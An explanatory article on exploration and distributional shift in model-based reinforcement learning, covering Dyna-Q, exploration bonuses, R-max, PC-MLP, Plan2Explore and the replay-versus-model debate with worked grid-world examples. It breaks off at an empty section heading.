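# Exploration coverage and distributional shift in model-based reinforcement learning

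## How an agent with a world model gathers experience

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. After the agent acts, its surroundings respond and it receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. Over many attempts, the agent learns to choose actions that bring more reward. Model-based reinforcement learning adds a world model, which is a learned predictor of the next state, and often the reward, given the current state and action. The agent can use this model to simulate actions before, or instead of, trying them for real.

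An agent with a world model gathers its own training data, unlike a program that learns to label photographs from a collection someone else assembled. The agent has data only about the states it has visited, and it chooses where to go by planning. Planning can therefore widen or narrow the agent's experience, and the rules it learns from that experience may fail when conditions change.

### A small grid world

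For example, an agent might move through a grid four squares wide (columns A to D) and three high (rows 1 to 3). It starts in A1, at the bottom left, and its goal is D1, at the bottom right. A wall fills B1 and B2, so the only way from left to right is through B3, at the top.

Each open square is a state. In every state the agent has four actions: up, down, left and right. An action moves the agent one square, unless the wall or the edge of the grid blocks it, in which case the agent stays where it is. A transition consists of the state, action, reward and next state of one step. The transition into the goal earns a reward of 1, and every other transition earns 0. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and the next one begins in A1.

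The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, with each reward multiplied by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9 and the shortest route reaches the reward on its seventh move, the return from the start is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. A route that wastes two moves has a return of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. An agent that maximises return will therefore favour shorter routes to the reward, even without an explicit rule about speed.

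A policy gives the probability that the agent will take each action in each state. An action-value, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. An agent with accurate action-values for the best policy would only have to pick the action with the highest value in each state. But its estimates usually start at zero, and it has to try actions that look unpromising to find out what they do. A common method is to take the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random action with some small probability.

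### Learning with and without a model

A model-free agent learns values or a policy directly from experience, without a world model. Q-learning is the standard example. After each real transition from s to s′ with reward r, the agent corrects one value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and α (alpha) sets the size of the correction. The part in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better one, which combines the reward just received with the value of the next state. Suppose α is 0.5 and the agent happens to reach the goal for the first time by moving right from C1. The value of "right" in C1 rises from 0 to 0.5, and nothing else changes. The square above, C2, gains no value until the agent walks through it again in a later episode.

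Plain Q-learning uses each transition once and then discards it. With experience replay, the agent stores real transitions in a buffer and trains on them again later. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes such a buffer as a mixture of transitions from every policy the agent has followed, all of which help to train the next policy. It contrasts this with offline reinforcement learning, where some other policy collected the data once and the agent cannot add to it.

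A world model can also be a simple table of past outcomes. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2018) describes a count-based version for environments with an element of chance. The estimated probability of landing in s′ after taking a in s is the number of times that happened, divided by the number of times the agent took a in s. If the floor of A2 were slippery, and "up" had worked in eight tries out of ten, the table would give 0.8 for A3 and 0.2 for staying in A2. Such tables become impossibly large when the state is a camera image or a robot's posture, so designers use function approximation, now mostly neural networks, which predict the outcome of a new situation from its resemblance to old ones.

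By Moerland and colleagues' definition, a model gives the agent reversible access to the environment's dynamics. In the real grid, the agent must continue from wherever its last move left it. With a model, it can query any square and any action, in any order and as often as it likes. They also remark that there is little difference between replay and model-based learning, because a replay buffer works like a table of unsummarised transitions. This is clearly right for small tables, since a buffer and a tabular model both return only what has happened. The two differ when the model generalises. A neural network also predicts what follows from a state and action that the agent has never tried, and that prediction may be a useful extrapolation or quite wrong.

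### The Dyna-Q loop

The oldest and simplest design that puts acting, learning and planning together is Dyna. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, presented it as a single process that works by turns on the world and on a learned model of the world. Dyna-Q is the variant built on Q-learning. For every real step the agent goes through four stages:

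1. **Act.** In state s the agent picks an action a, usually the one with the highest value, and observes the reward r and the next state s′.
2. **Learn from the real transition.** It applies the Q-learning correction to Q(s, a).
3. **Update the model.** It writes r and s′ into the model's entry for (s, a). The basic version assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, so the latest observation replaces the earlier one.
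4. **Plan.** It repeats the following n times: draw at random a state and action that it has tried before, look up the predicted reward and next state, and apply the same Q-learning correction to this modelled transition.

With n = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning. With planning, an agent that has just reached the goal by chance can spread value backwards along its route before it takes another real step. Suppose it came down the right-hand side, through C3 and C2. If stage 4 draws "down" in C2, the model returns C1 with a reward of 0, and the value of that action becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. If the next draw is "down" in C3, the value of that action becomes about 0.10.

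Stages 2 and 4 make the same correction to the values. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they differ only in where the transition comes from: the environment in one case, the learned model in the other. Because the correction treats modelled and real transitions alike, a mistake in the model affects the values with the same weight as a fact. The survey also notes that the full loop has no closed-form guarantee of convergence, except that the estimates of transitions and rewards become consistent under the agent's own pattern of visits, meaning that they become accurate where the agent keeps visiting.

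Dyna-style planning trains a policy or value function on transitions generated by a world model, alongside real ones. A rollout is a sequence of states and rewards that the world model predicts from a starting state. In Dyna-Q, each rollout is one step long and starts from a state-action pair the agent has tried. Model-based policy optimisation, a later method from 2019, starts from states the agent has observed and runs its current policy in the model for a few steps. Longer rollouts move further from the data, and errors compound because each prediction is the input to the next.

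### Planning in advance and planning on the spot

Dyna-Q plans in the background, updating its values before the agent arrives in a square. The agent then chooses an action by looking up those values. An agent can instead plan at the moment of action, which Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe as a computation whose output is one action for the current state. The agent runs the model forward from that state, compares the predicted outcomes of different actions, and acts. It usually discards the estimates afterward and starts planning again in the next state.

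Background planning suits tasks that need quick reactions, while planning on the spot concentrates the computation on the decision at hand. There is a further difference once the world changes. An agent that plans on the spot consults its model before each action, so a correction to the model can alter the very next move. A policy trained in advance goes on reflecting the old predictions until further training revises it. (The boundary is not perfectly clean. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines whether agents trained without any world model nevertheless come to plan at decision time.)

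DeepMind's MuZero, introduced by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, uses three learned functions. The first turns past observations, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, into a hidden state, which is a numerical summary. The second takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third predicts from a hidden state which moves are promising and how much return will follow. Before every move, MuZero runs a tree search over imagined continuations, with 800 simulations in board games and 50 in Atari, then samples its move in proportion to how often the search tried each option. Completed episodes go into a replay buffer. Training takes stored sequences, unrolls the model for five steps using the actions actually taken, and adjusts all three functions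 to match the observed rewards, the returns that followed and the moves the search preferred. The search therefore improves the stored policy as well as the current move. The hidden state only has to support predictions of reward, value and policy, so it may omit other details, including some needed to redraw the screen or perform a different task.

Dreamer, a family of agents that can learn from images and other inputs, plans in advance. It compresses observations into a compact latent state and learns how that state changes with each action. It then generates many imagined trajectories and uses them to train a policy and a value function. When Dreamer acts, the policy chooses directly, without a search. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places Dreamer in a line that began with PlaNet, which used the same kind of compact model to plan online. Wang and colleagues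 point out that a policy trained in imagination may never query the model again once in use, and can still retain the regularities and biases of the imagined experience. It is also hard to tell from outside what the latent state has kept of the physical scene.

### How the policy decides what the model learns

In all these designs, the model's predictions shape the policy, the policy determines which transitions the agent collects, and the model then learns from those transitions.

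*Locality Sensitive Sparse Encoding for Learning World Models Online* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) illustrates part of this loop in a grid world. A Q-learning agent begins with a random policy and wanders widely. As it improves, its visits shrink to a band around the shortest path. A neural network that learns the dynamics from this stream then begins to make errors in squares the agent has stopped visiting. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data overwrites what the network had learned from the old. The usual remedy is to keep all past experience and retrain on it periodically, which takes more memory and computation the longer the agent runs.

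The agent in that illustration uses Q-learning without planning, and its visits still narrow. Any agent that gets better at a task tends to spend less time elsewhere. Planning speeds this up, because many updates follow each real step, and it also lets the model's errors affect which data the agent collects. If the model overestimates the value of a square, the agent goes there and collects the evidence that corrects the error, but if the model underestimates it, the agent stays away and the error can last. Designers can counteract this with an intrinsic reward, which the agent gives itself for novelty or uncertainty.

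An inexact model can still be useful. Alver and Precup call a model "performance-resembling" for a given set of policies if any policy that does at least as well as another in the model also does at least as well in the real environment. A crude model may meet this definition for two policies, but each added policy brings more comparisons that must be correct, so fewer models qualify. Alver and Precup use the idea to compare two styles of planning, but it also applies to the experience-gathering loop, because planning keeps producing new policies. A model that ranked the early policies correctly may misrank later ones. In the worst case, the agent ends up with a policy that scores well in the model only by relying on the model's errors, a problem known as model exploitation.

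### Coverage and the density ratio

Coverage is how well the collected data include the state-action pairs on which later decisions depend. To put a number on it, choose a target policy, the one whose behaviour the agent needs to predict or evaluate. Levine and colleagues write d^π(s) for the share of its time that a policy π spends in state s. Multiplying by the probability that π takes action a there gives the share of steps that fall on the pair, d^π(s, a). Let μ(s, a) be the share of the collected data that falls on the same pair. The density ratio is

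w(s, a) = d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

If a state-action pair accounts for 20% of the target policy's visits but only 1% of the data, the ratio of these frequencies is 0.20 / 0.01 = 20. A dataset of 1,000 transitions would contain 10 records of the pair, whereas 1,000 steps of the target policy would include about 200. To make the data represent the target policy, each record would have to be weighted by 20, which would also magnify any chance error in those 10 records. The ratio is 1 when the pair is equally common in the data and under the policy, and below 1 when it is more common in the data.

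Now let the pair become rarer in the data. At 0.1% the ratio is 200 and at 0.01% it is 2,000. With no records at all, the fraction has zero underneath and the ratio is infinite. No weighting can repair this, because twenty times nothing is still nothing. Whatever the agent predicts about such a pair, it has extrapolated from other pairs or simply assumed. (A pair that neither the target policy nor the data ever visit does no harm.)

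In the grid, the ratio depends heavily on the target policy. There are nine squares besides the goal and four actions in each, which makes 36 pairs. If an agent has tried them all equally often, each makes up about 2.8% of the data. A policy that always follows one shortest route, down column C, uses seven pairs at about 14% each, so its ratio on each of them is 36/7, or roughly 5. If the data instead come entirely from an agent that always takes this route, the ratio is 1 on all seven pairs. Another seven-move route continues from C3 to D3 and goes down column D. For a policy that takes it, the ratio on those same data is infinite on three pairs, beginning with "right" in C3. Narrow data can therefore be very good for evaluating the policy that produced them but useless for judging an equally good alternative.

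The ratio counts records, so it does not measure whether a network has forgotten what it learned from them. It also does not account for generalisation, which may let the network predict correctly where records are missing.

### When conditions change

Liu and colleagues list several reasons why the distribution of an agent's data shifts over time, including a continually changing policy, changes in which states the agent visits, and even changes in the environment's dynamics.

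Policy-induced shift is a change in the states and actions an agent encounters, caused by a change in its own policy. In the grid, it occurs when the agent switches from column C to column D. The squares behave as before, so the old records are all still accurate, but the agent may have too few records of column D.

Environment shift is a change in the dynamics, layouts or observations the agent faces. For example, someone might block B3 and open B1, or repaint the walls, or the robot's motor might weaken. Records collected before the change can then be false, even for a state-action pair with a density ratio of 1 and hundreds of records, because all of them might describe a passage that no longer exists.

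Task shift is a change in the reward or goal while the dynamics stay the same. If the goal moves from D1 to A3, a correct model of how the agent moves remains correct, but the reward predictions and action-values need revision. Coverage can also drop sharply, because the new goal requires a different policy, which may depend on squares the agent had no reason to visit before.

The three kinds of shift often occur together. When the gap in the wall moves, the agent plans a new route through squares where it has little data, so the environment shift also causes a policy-induced shift.

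Exploration can expose an overgeneralised rule, which is a pattern that held in the training data but that the agent also applies where it fails. Suppose a neural world model trains on many grids in which every wall is grey and every open square is white. The rule "grey squares block movement" fits the data perfectly, so the training error doesn't reveal the problem. The agent then enters a grid whose shortest route crosses a square of grey paving that doesn't block movement. The model predicts that the step onto it will fail, so the planner chooses a longer route and the agent collects no transition that would contradict the rule.

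A lookup table cannot make the mistake of applying a rule from one square to another, because it has a separate entry for each square. Its entries can only be missing or out of date. A policy can also learn a rule that fails in a new grid, even if the agent's model of that grid is accurate. For example, if the gap in the wall was always in the top row during training, the policy can learn to climb to the top first and keep doing so in a grid where the gap is at the bottom.

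## Changing mazes: Dyna-Q, Dyna-Q+ and exploration bonuses

A Dyna-Q agent's table goes out of date when the world changes. Sutton tested the effect of this with two mazes whose walls move partway through the experiment. Each maze is a six-by-nine grid with a barrier between the start and the goal. The moves and rewards are the same as in the earlier small grid, and the agent makes ten planning updates for every real step.

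The experiments compared three agents. Dyna-Q− is the plain Dyna-Q of the previous section. Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus for actions the agent has not tried for a long time. Dyna-AHC is a related design that stores its policy separately from its value estimates, as a set of tendencies that learning and planning strengthen or weaken.

### A path closes, a path opens

In the blocking maze, a short path runs around the right end of the barrier. After 1,000 steps, when the agents usually knew this path well, Sutton closed it and opened a longer one around the left end. He then ran the agents for another 2,000 steps and averaged the results over 50 runs. Dyna-AHC, Dyna-Q and Dyna-Q+ all found the short path before the change, Dyna-Q+ much sooner than the others. After the change, Dyna-Q and Dyna-Q+ reliably found the new path within about 800 steps, while Dyna-AHC collected almost no more reward.

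Sutton plots these results as cumulative reward, so a steeper slope means a higher rate of reward. *Worksheet 9* (2019), a university course handout, reprints later versions of the plots for Dyna-Q and Dyna-Q+. The totals are small, with vertical axes that end at 150 rewards for the 3,000 steps of the blocking maze and at 400 for the 6,000 steps of the second maze.

Plain Dyna-Q recovers from the blocked path because its model's error is optimistic. The model still predicts a way through, so the agent goes there, bumps into the wall and overwrites the false entry. The action values take longer to correct. In the small grid of the previous section, "right" in A3 is worth 0.9⁴, or 0.66, once the agent knows the route. If B3 is then blocked, moving right leaves the agent in A3 with no reward, so the Q-learning target is 0.9 times the best value in A3, which is still the value of "right" itself.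 With α at 0.5, each correction removes only 5% of that value.

After three corrections, the value of "right" has dropped to 0.56. "Left" in A3 only bumps into the edge of the grid, but its old value is still 0.59, so the agent tries it next. The squares below are also overvalued because their values came from A3, and they in turn keep the value of "down" in A3 too high. Learning and planning have to lower all these values before the agent searches elsewhere, which probably accounts for much of the 800-step gap.

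The shortcut maze starts with only a long path, around the left end of the barrier. After 3,000 steps, by which time all three agents had learned this path, Sutton opened a shorter one on the right and left the old one in place. Only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut. The other two kept collecting reward at the same rate.

This time the model is too pessimistic. If we restore the small grid and remove the wall at B1, the agent can walk along the bottom row. The new route takes three moves and has a return of 0.81, against 0.53 for the old one. But the agent tried "right" in A1 long ago, and its model still predicts that the move will leave it in A1. Planning therefore values "right" at 0.9 × 0.53, or 0.48, and the agent goes up instead. More planning doesn't change this value, because it uses the same model entry. The old route still works, so the agent encounters nothing along it that contradicts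 the model.

In this small grid, an occasional random move could lead the agent to the opening, which is next to the start. Random moves help much less when the shortcut is several squares off the usual route. If the agent acts at random one time in ten and chooses evenly among four moves, a particular random move has a probability of 2.5%, and five particular ones in a row have a probability of about one in 100 million. Planning has narrowed the agent's experience here, because the more thoroughly the agent works out the consequences of the old model, the more consistently it stays away from the one place where it could discover the model's error.

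### A bonus that grows with neglect

For each state-action pair, Dyna-Q+ records τ (tau), the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that state for real. In planning, it replaces the modelled reward r with

r + κ√τ

where κ (kappa) is a small constant. The longer the agent has left an action alone, the greater the chance that its result has changed. Dyna-Q+ may also plan with actions it has never tried, which the model at first assumes will earn nothing and leave the agent where it is.

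With κ = 0.001, an action untried for 10,000 steps gets a bonus of 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. In A1, this raises the value of "right" from 0.48 to 0.58, above the 0.53 for "up", so the agent tries the move and discovers the opening. Leaving aside bonuses elsewhere in the grid, "right" would have overtaken "up" after about 2,800 steps, when κ√τ first exceeds the 0.053 difference between their values.

Planning also passes the bonus back to distant states, as it does with reward from the goal. If the neglected action is ten moves away, it adds 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.035, to the value of setting out. That is small, but a neglected region contains many such actions. Taking ten of them in succession is worth 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁹), or 0.65, which is more than the goal is worth from A1. The agent can therefore plan a long trip into a part of the maze it has ignored.

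Only a real trial resets τ, so an imagined trial does not use up the bonus. In the model, "right" in A1 leads back to A1, where the same bonus is available again. Repeated planning therefore pushes the value of the move towards 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, which equals the reward for reaching the goal.

A simpler design leaves the values unchanged and adds the bonus only when the agent chooses its next action, by picking the one with the highest Q(s, a) + κ√τ. In A1 the outcome is the same, because 0.48 + 0.1 still exceeds 0.53. The designs differ when the neglected action lies beyond squares whose actions the agent has tried recently. In the simpler design, the bonus for that action doesn't raise the values of the actions leading to it, so the agent may never head towards it.

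The simpler design does have advantages. Its values remain estimates of real reward, and when the agent retries an action and finds nothing new, the action's extra appeal disappears immediately, whereas Dyna-Q+ needs more updates to bring the inflated value down.

The bonus helps even before a wall moves, and *Worksheet 9* asks students to explain why. The bonus probably helps because untried actions accumulate it from the first step, so the agent searches new squares more systematically than one that wanders until it happens to reach the goal. Weatherwax re-ran the shortcut maze with 0, 5 and 50 planning steps and reported on a personal website that Dyna-Q+ earned more total reward in every case. Extra planning did not make up for the missing bonus. With 50 planning steps, the initial action-values also seemed to matter a great deal, and poor ones could make it hard for the agent to settle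 on a good policy.

### R-max and optimism under uncertainty

The blocking maze suggests a general strategy of making the model optimistic on purpose, since an optimistic mistake leads the agent to the evidence against it. *R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) starts with a model in which every action in every state returns the largest possible reward. The agent always follows the best policy for its current model. Once it has tried a state-action pair a set number of times, it treats the pair as known and replaces the optimistic entry with what it observed.

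In the small grid, a reward of 1 on every future step would be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while the goal gives a reward of 1 only once. An agent with these beliefs will therefore explore every unknown pair it can reach before it settles on a route.

This works because the agent's policy either earns about as much as the model predicts, and is therefore close to the best available, or leads to a pair that the agent does not yet know. The second outcome can happen only a limited number of times, because the number of pairs is finite. Brafman and Tennenholtz show that the agent reaches a near-optimal average reward in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of quantities such as the number of states.

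Kearns and Singh had proved similar bounds in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002) for E³, an algorithm that explicitly chooses when to explore and when to collect reward. R-max doesn't need to make this choice explicitly, and it also applies to zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

The argument assumes that the environment does not change. The κ√τ bonus starts growing again after each trial of a state-action pair, but R-max permanently drops its optimistic value estimate for a pair after enough trials. An R-max agent that had tested the barrier that many times before the shortcut opened would miss the shortcut, as plain Dyna-Q does.

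### PC-MLP and the policy cover

Counting trials works for squares in a maze. It fails for a robot whose state is a set of joint angles and speeds, since the robot hardly ever returns to exactly the same state. Song and Sun (2021), in *PC-MLP*, use similarity in place of counts. Their agent also keeps every policy it has learned, in a growing collection they call a policy cover. Each round has five steps:

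1. Run the newest policy in the real environment and describe each state-action pair it visits by a list of numbers, the features φ(s, a).
2. Add these to a matrix Σ, which records the combinations of features that all the policies in the cover have met so far.
3. Fit the world model to transitions from the whole cover.
4. Give every pair the bonus 2c√(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), up to a maximum of H, the length of an episode. The constant c sets the strength of exploration.
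5. Plan in the model for the policy with the highest total of reward and bonus, and add it to the cover.

Training on data from the whole cover in step 3 protects the model from catastrophic forgetting. In the simplest case of step 4, each pair has its own feature. The matrix then holds roughly how often the policies visit each pair, and the bonus is proportional to one divided by the square root of that number. If the policies visit one pair a hundredth as often as another, its bonus is about ten times as large. The bonus is therefore high where the pair's share of the data, μ in the previous section, is low. When pairs share features, the bonus also shrinks for pairs that merely resemble familiar ones.

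Song and Sun prove that the method finds a near-optimal policy from a polynomial number of samples in two mathematical families of environment. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true dynamics and that the planner always finds the best policy for the model. Their practical version relaxes this setup, using a neural network as the model and a replay buffer in place of fresh runs of the old policies. The features come from another network with random, untrained weights, an idea used earlier in random network distillation, a model-free bonus.

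The main experiments used tasks in which reward is rare. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak motor has to climb out of a valley. Song and Sun gave the agent a small penalty for using the motor and a reward of 100 for reaching the goal. An agent that has never seen the goal does best by barely moving, so its model learns only about the area around the start. They set up Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, in the same way. PC-MLP reached the best possible performance in both tasks after a few model updates, while the other model-based agents failed completely. One of those, PETS-GT, used the true dynamics instead of a learned model, so an accurate model was not enough, presumably because the agent's search never found a sequence of actions that led to the goal.

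In a third test, a simulated ant in a U-shaped maze received small rewards for moving and none for reaching new places. PC-MLP soon covered the whole maze, whereas random exploration stayed near the start. Policies from different rounds covered different parts of the maze, and together their paths covered it fairly evenly.

Song and Sun also ran ten standard movement tasks with frequent rewards, where exploration should matter less. After 200,000 real steps, PC-MLP had the best score in five of them, and its average rank was 2.4 among 11 algorithms. On a walking task it scored 1,874, against 313 for the next best algorithm, though its four runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 927. On one of the swimming tasks it scored only 162, against 336 for the best algorithm. Song and Sun took the other algorithms' scores from an earlier benchmark, so the comparison depends on how closely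 the test conditions matched.

### Plan2Explore and ensemble disagreement

Camera images are even harder to handle, because two views of the same scene can differ in thousands of pixels. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) measures uncertainty by training several predictors on the same experience. The predictors agree where the agent has plenty of data and tend to differ where it has little, because there their predictions depend on chance differences in training. The agent can therefore use the spread of the predictions as an intrinsic reward.

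Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, combined this reward with Dreamer's training in imagination. Their agent, Plan2Explore, begins with a few random episodes. It then trains a world model and five small predictors, each of which takes the model's latent state and an action and predicts a numerical summary of the next image. For K predictors with predictions μ₁ to μ_K and mean μ′, the disagreement is their variance:

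D(s, a) = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ (μ_k − μ′)²

Suppose the five predictions for one number in the summary are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.1. After the agent has visited the place and trained on the result, the predictions might run from 0.58 to 0.62 in steps of 0.01. The variance would then be 0.00025, so the agent would have little reason to explore the place again.

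Plan2Explore trains an exploration policy on imagined trajectories to maximise disagreement over many future steps. It then runs that policy in the real environment, adds the new data and repeats. An ordinary curiosity bonus rewards the agent for prediction error, which the agent can calculate only after it has seen what happened, when the experience is no longer new. The agent can calculate disagreement without a real outcome, so it can use the model to find states where disagreement is high before visiting them.

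When exploration ends, the agent receives a reward function for a specific task. It uses this function to label its stored data, learns to predict the reward and trains a new policy entirely on experience simulated by its learned model. Sekar and colleagues tested the resulting policies on 20 simulated control tasks with image inputs, after 3.5 million environment steps of exploration. A perfect score is 1,000. For comparison, they trained Dreamer on each task, giving it the task's rewards from the start.

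| Task | Plan2Explore | Curiosity | Random actions | Dreamer, with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 tasks | 564 | 489 | 342 | 695 |
| Cheetah run | 784 | 496 | 1 | 889 |
| Hopper hop | 433 | 390 | 12 | 337 |
| Finger turn hard | 271 | 290 | 464 | 436 |
| Quadruped walk | 183 | 368 | 130 | 921 |

Sekar and colleagues conclude that Plan2Explore almost matches Dreamer. It reaches 81% of Dreamer's score on average, which is impressive for an agent that explored without knowing the task, but results varied widely between tasks. Among Plan2Explore, curiosity and random actions, Plan2Explore did best on ten tasks, curiosity on six and random actions on four. Plan2Explore fell far short of Dreamer in the quadruped task, so its exploration evidently hadn't collected the data it needed for walking.

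The clearest evidence for planning comes from comparing Plan2Explore with a variant that used the same disagreement reward but could plan only one step beyond its stored data. Both explored for a million steps and then trained on each of eight tasks for another 150,000. Plan2Explore's average score was 644 and the variant's was 259, a gain that came from planning further ahead.

In another test, Sekar and colleagues trained Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run forwards, then used its data to train policies for running backwards and for flipping in either direction. These policies did about as well as ones trained on randomly collected data, while Plan2Explore did better on all three tasks. Only the task had changed, but Dreamer's data covered too little of what the new tasks required.

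Task scores measure coverage only indirectly. *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2024) examines the stored data directly. Its agent, MoReFree, must learn without anyone returning it to the start after each attempt, and it trains its exploration policy on Plan2Explore's disagreement reward. Maps of its replay buffer show visits across the whole state space, while maps for four other agents show mostly rarely visited areas. MoReFree also practises moving back and forth between start and goal, which adds data there, so the disagreement reward may not explain all of the coverage.

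### The cost of curiosity and the problem of noise

Exploration bonuses reduce the reward an agent earns when nothing is changing. Sutton acknowledged that in the shortcut maze, Dyna-Q+ earned reward at a slightly lower rate than Dyna-Q− before the wall opened, and he expected it to do worse eventually in any fixed environment. In the small grid, one wasted move every 2,800 steps makes little difference. But the number of neglected actions grows with the size of the environment, and √τ has no upper limit, so the agent will keep returning to even the least promising of them.

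Song and Sun found a similar drawback when they varied the strength of the bonus. On the walking task, c = 0.1 worked better than no bonus, but with c = 1 the agent explored too much and did worse. In Mountain Car, c = 1 was too weak to have any effect. So the right strength depends on the task, and the designer may not know it beforehand.

One option is to let the bonus disappear as the agent learns. In Mountain Car, the average bonus in PC-MLP fell almost to zero within the first few rounds. This removes the lasting loss of reward from exploring, but also the protection against change, since the agent no longer has a reason to go back and check an old wall. Sutton instead proposed a further learning process that would adjust the bonus to how changeable the environment is. That seems better for an agent that must keep working for a long time, though the agent would have to notice changes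 before it could learn how common they are.

The agent can also explore before any reward is at stake, as Plan2Explore does. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) applies this approach to robots that train their own vision. In its method, DySCOVER, a world model supplies an additional curiosity signal, which guides the robot towards experiences that will improve its vision model. The main test is how well the vision model reconstructs unseen images from a separate collection. The robot explores only to gather informative data, so it has no task reward to lose, although exploration still takes its time.

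An agent that earns a bonus for prediction error could watch random noise forever, because the error never falls. For example, if a screen shows 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25. Bonuses based on time or visits do not have this weakness in a maze, since they depend only on when or how often the agent tried an action.

Sekar and colleagues argue that disagreement also avoids the trap. With enough data, all five predictors learn to predict 0.5, and the variance between them falls to zero even though each is still wrong on every toss. The argument is sound, but it depends on how much data the predictors have. If each had learned from its own 10 tosses, the expected variance between them would be 0.025, and it would take 1,000 tosses each to reduce it to 0.00025. Until then, the screen can draw the agent away from places where it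 would learn something useful.

A screen that shows a stream of new images could keep the agent watching for much longer, because the predictors would keep receiving latent states for which they have little data. Sekar and colleagues' experiments do not include a deliberate source of noise. Their scores show that disagreement is useful for exploring simulated bodies, but not how quickly it would fall when the agent watches a flickering screen.

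## Two-wall mazes: when imagined experience corrects a wrong rule

Plan2Explore uses a world model to decide where to gather data. A Dyna-style agent also trains its values on the model's predictions. The benefit of this is less obvious, because the model learned from real transitions that the agent could have stored and replayed instead. If replay works as well, the predictions add computation and possible errors without improving what the agent learns.

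Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides made this case for replay in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019). Young, Ramesh and colleagues replied in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that a model can rule out mistakes that replay leaves in place, and used a nine-square maze to show how.

### The case for replay

Van Hasselt and colleagues define planning as any use of extra computation to improve predictions or behaviour without new data, which includes replay. In a small maze, they compared a Q-learning agent that replayed its transitions with a Dyna-Q agent that used neural networks as its model. Both needed fewer real steps as the number of updates per step rose, and they improved at a similar rate.

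Van Hasselt and colleagues argue that even a perfect model does no better than replay if the agent uses it only to generate transitions from states it has observed, and that an imperfect one adds errors. The model saves memory, but running a large network takes more computation than looking up a stored transition.

They tested the argument on Atari games. Kaiser and colleagues had recently introduced SimPLe, an agent that trains its policy only on transitions from a learned model. SimPLe played 26 games fairly well after about 100,000 real actions in each, or two hours of play, and compared favourably with Rainbow, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network and a replay buffer. But Rainbow's settings were meant for 50 million actions. Rainbow replayed only 8 transitions for every real action, while SimPLe generated about 150.

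Van Hasselt and colleagues made Rainbow learn after every action instead of every fourth, which raised the number of replayed transitions to 32 per action. They also let it start replaying sooner and had each correction take in 20 steps of real reward instead of 3. The adjusted agent matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 actions and was about 25% ahead after 100,000. It had replayed 3.2 million transitions by then, against SimPLe's 15.2 million generated ones. They report that it won in 17 of the 26 games, although the scores in their appendix put it ahead in only 16. Some of the differences were very large:

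| Game | Random play | SimPLe | Adjusted Rainbow | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.7 | 5.2 | −19.3 | 14.6 |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 12.7 | 1.9 | 30.5 |
| Crazy Climber | 10,781 | 39,828 | 16,185 | 35,829 |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 20.3 | 27.9 | 29.6 |
| James Bond | 29 | 125 | 302 | 303 |
| Hero | 1,027 | 1,295 | 6,857 | 30,826 |

In Pong and Breakout, the adjusted Rainbow learned almost nothing, while SimPLe made real progress. The experiment shows that the earlier comparison underrated replay. It is weaker evidence that replay is generally better, because the two agents differ in much more than the source of their transitions. The NeurIPS (2019) meta-review of *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* called the paper strong but urged its authors not to draw overly general conclusions, and added that even the title might be too general.

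### Acting on a wrong model and learning from one

Van Hasselt and colleagues objected to treating a model's transitions as real experience, not to models in general. Suppose the model predicts a shortcut that does not exist. An agent that uses the model only to choose its next move will go there and correct the model, as Dyna-Q did at the blocked path, so the error leads to useful exploration. An agent that uses the same prediction to update its values will raise the value of a real square because of a passage that does not exist.

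In a maze of four rooms, an agent learned its values from real transitions alone and used a model only to search ahead from its current square. Deeper searches led to faster learning. Another agent planned with a backward model, which predicts the state and action that came before a given state. If a backward model is wrong, the update changes the value of an imagined earlier state, which may not exist, and the values of real states suffer less. Backward planning led to faster learning than forward planning in this maze, although in the version without chance events, forward planning caught up later and matched replay after 2,000 episodes.

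Value updates can diverge even if the model is exact. For example, suppose two states share a single weight w, so that state 1 has value w and state 2 has value 2w. There are no rewards, so the correct weight is 0. If γ is 0.99 and w is 1, updating state 1 on a transition to state 2 gives a target of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. This update raises w, which also raises the value of state 2 and therefore the next target. Updates to state 2 lower w, because its value of 2w is above any target it can have. If the agent updates state 1 often enough and state 2 too rarely, w grows without limit.

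Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that this cannot happen for simple linear value predictions like these when the agent replays whole episodes uniformly, because the buffer then contains states and transitions in matching proportions. It can happen when the states come from the buffer and the transitions come from a model, though they stress that it doesn't have to. SimPLe, for example, was stable enough to learn.

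### A lock with two lights

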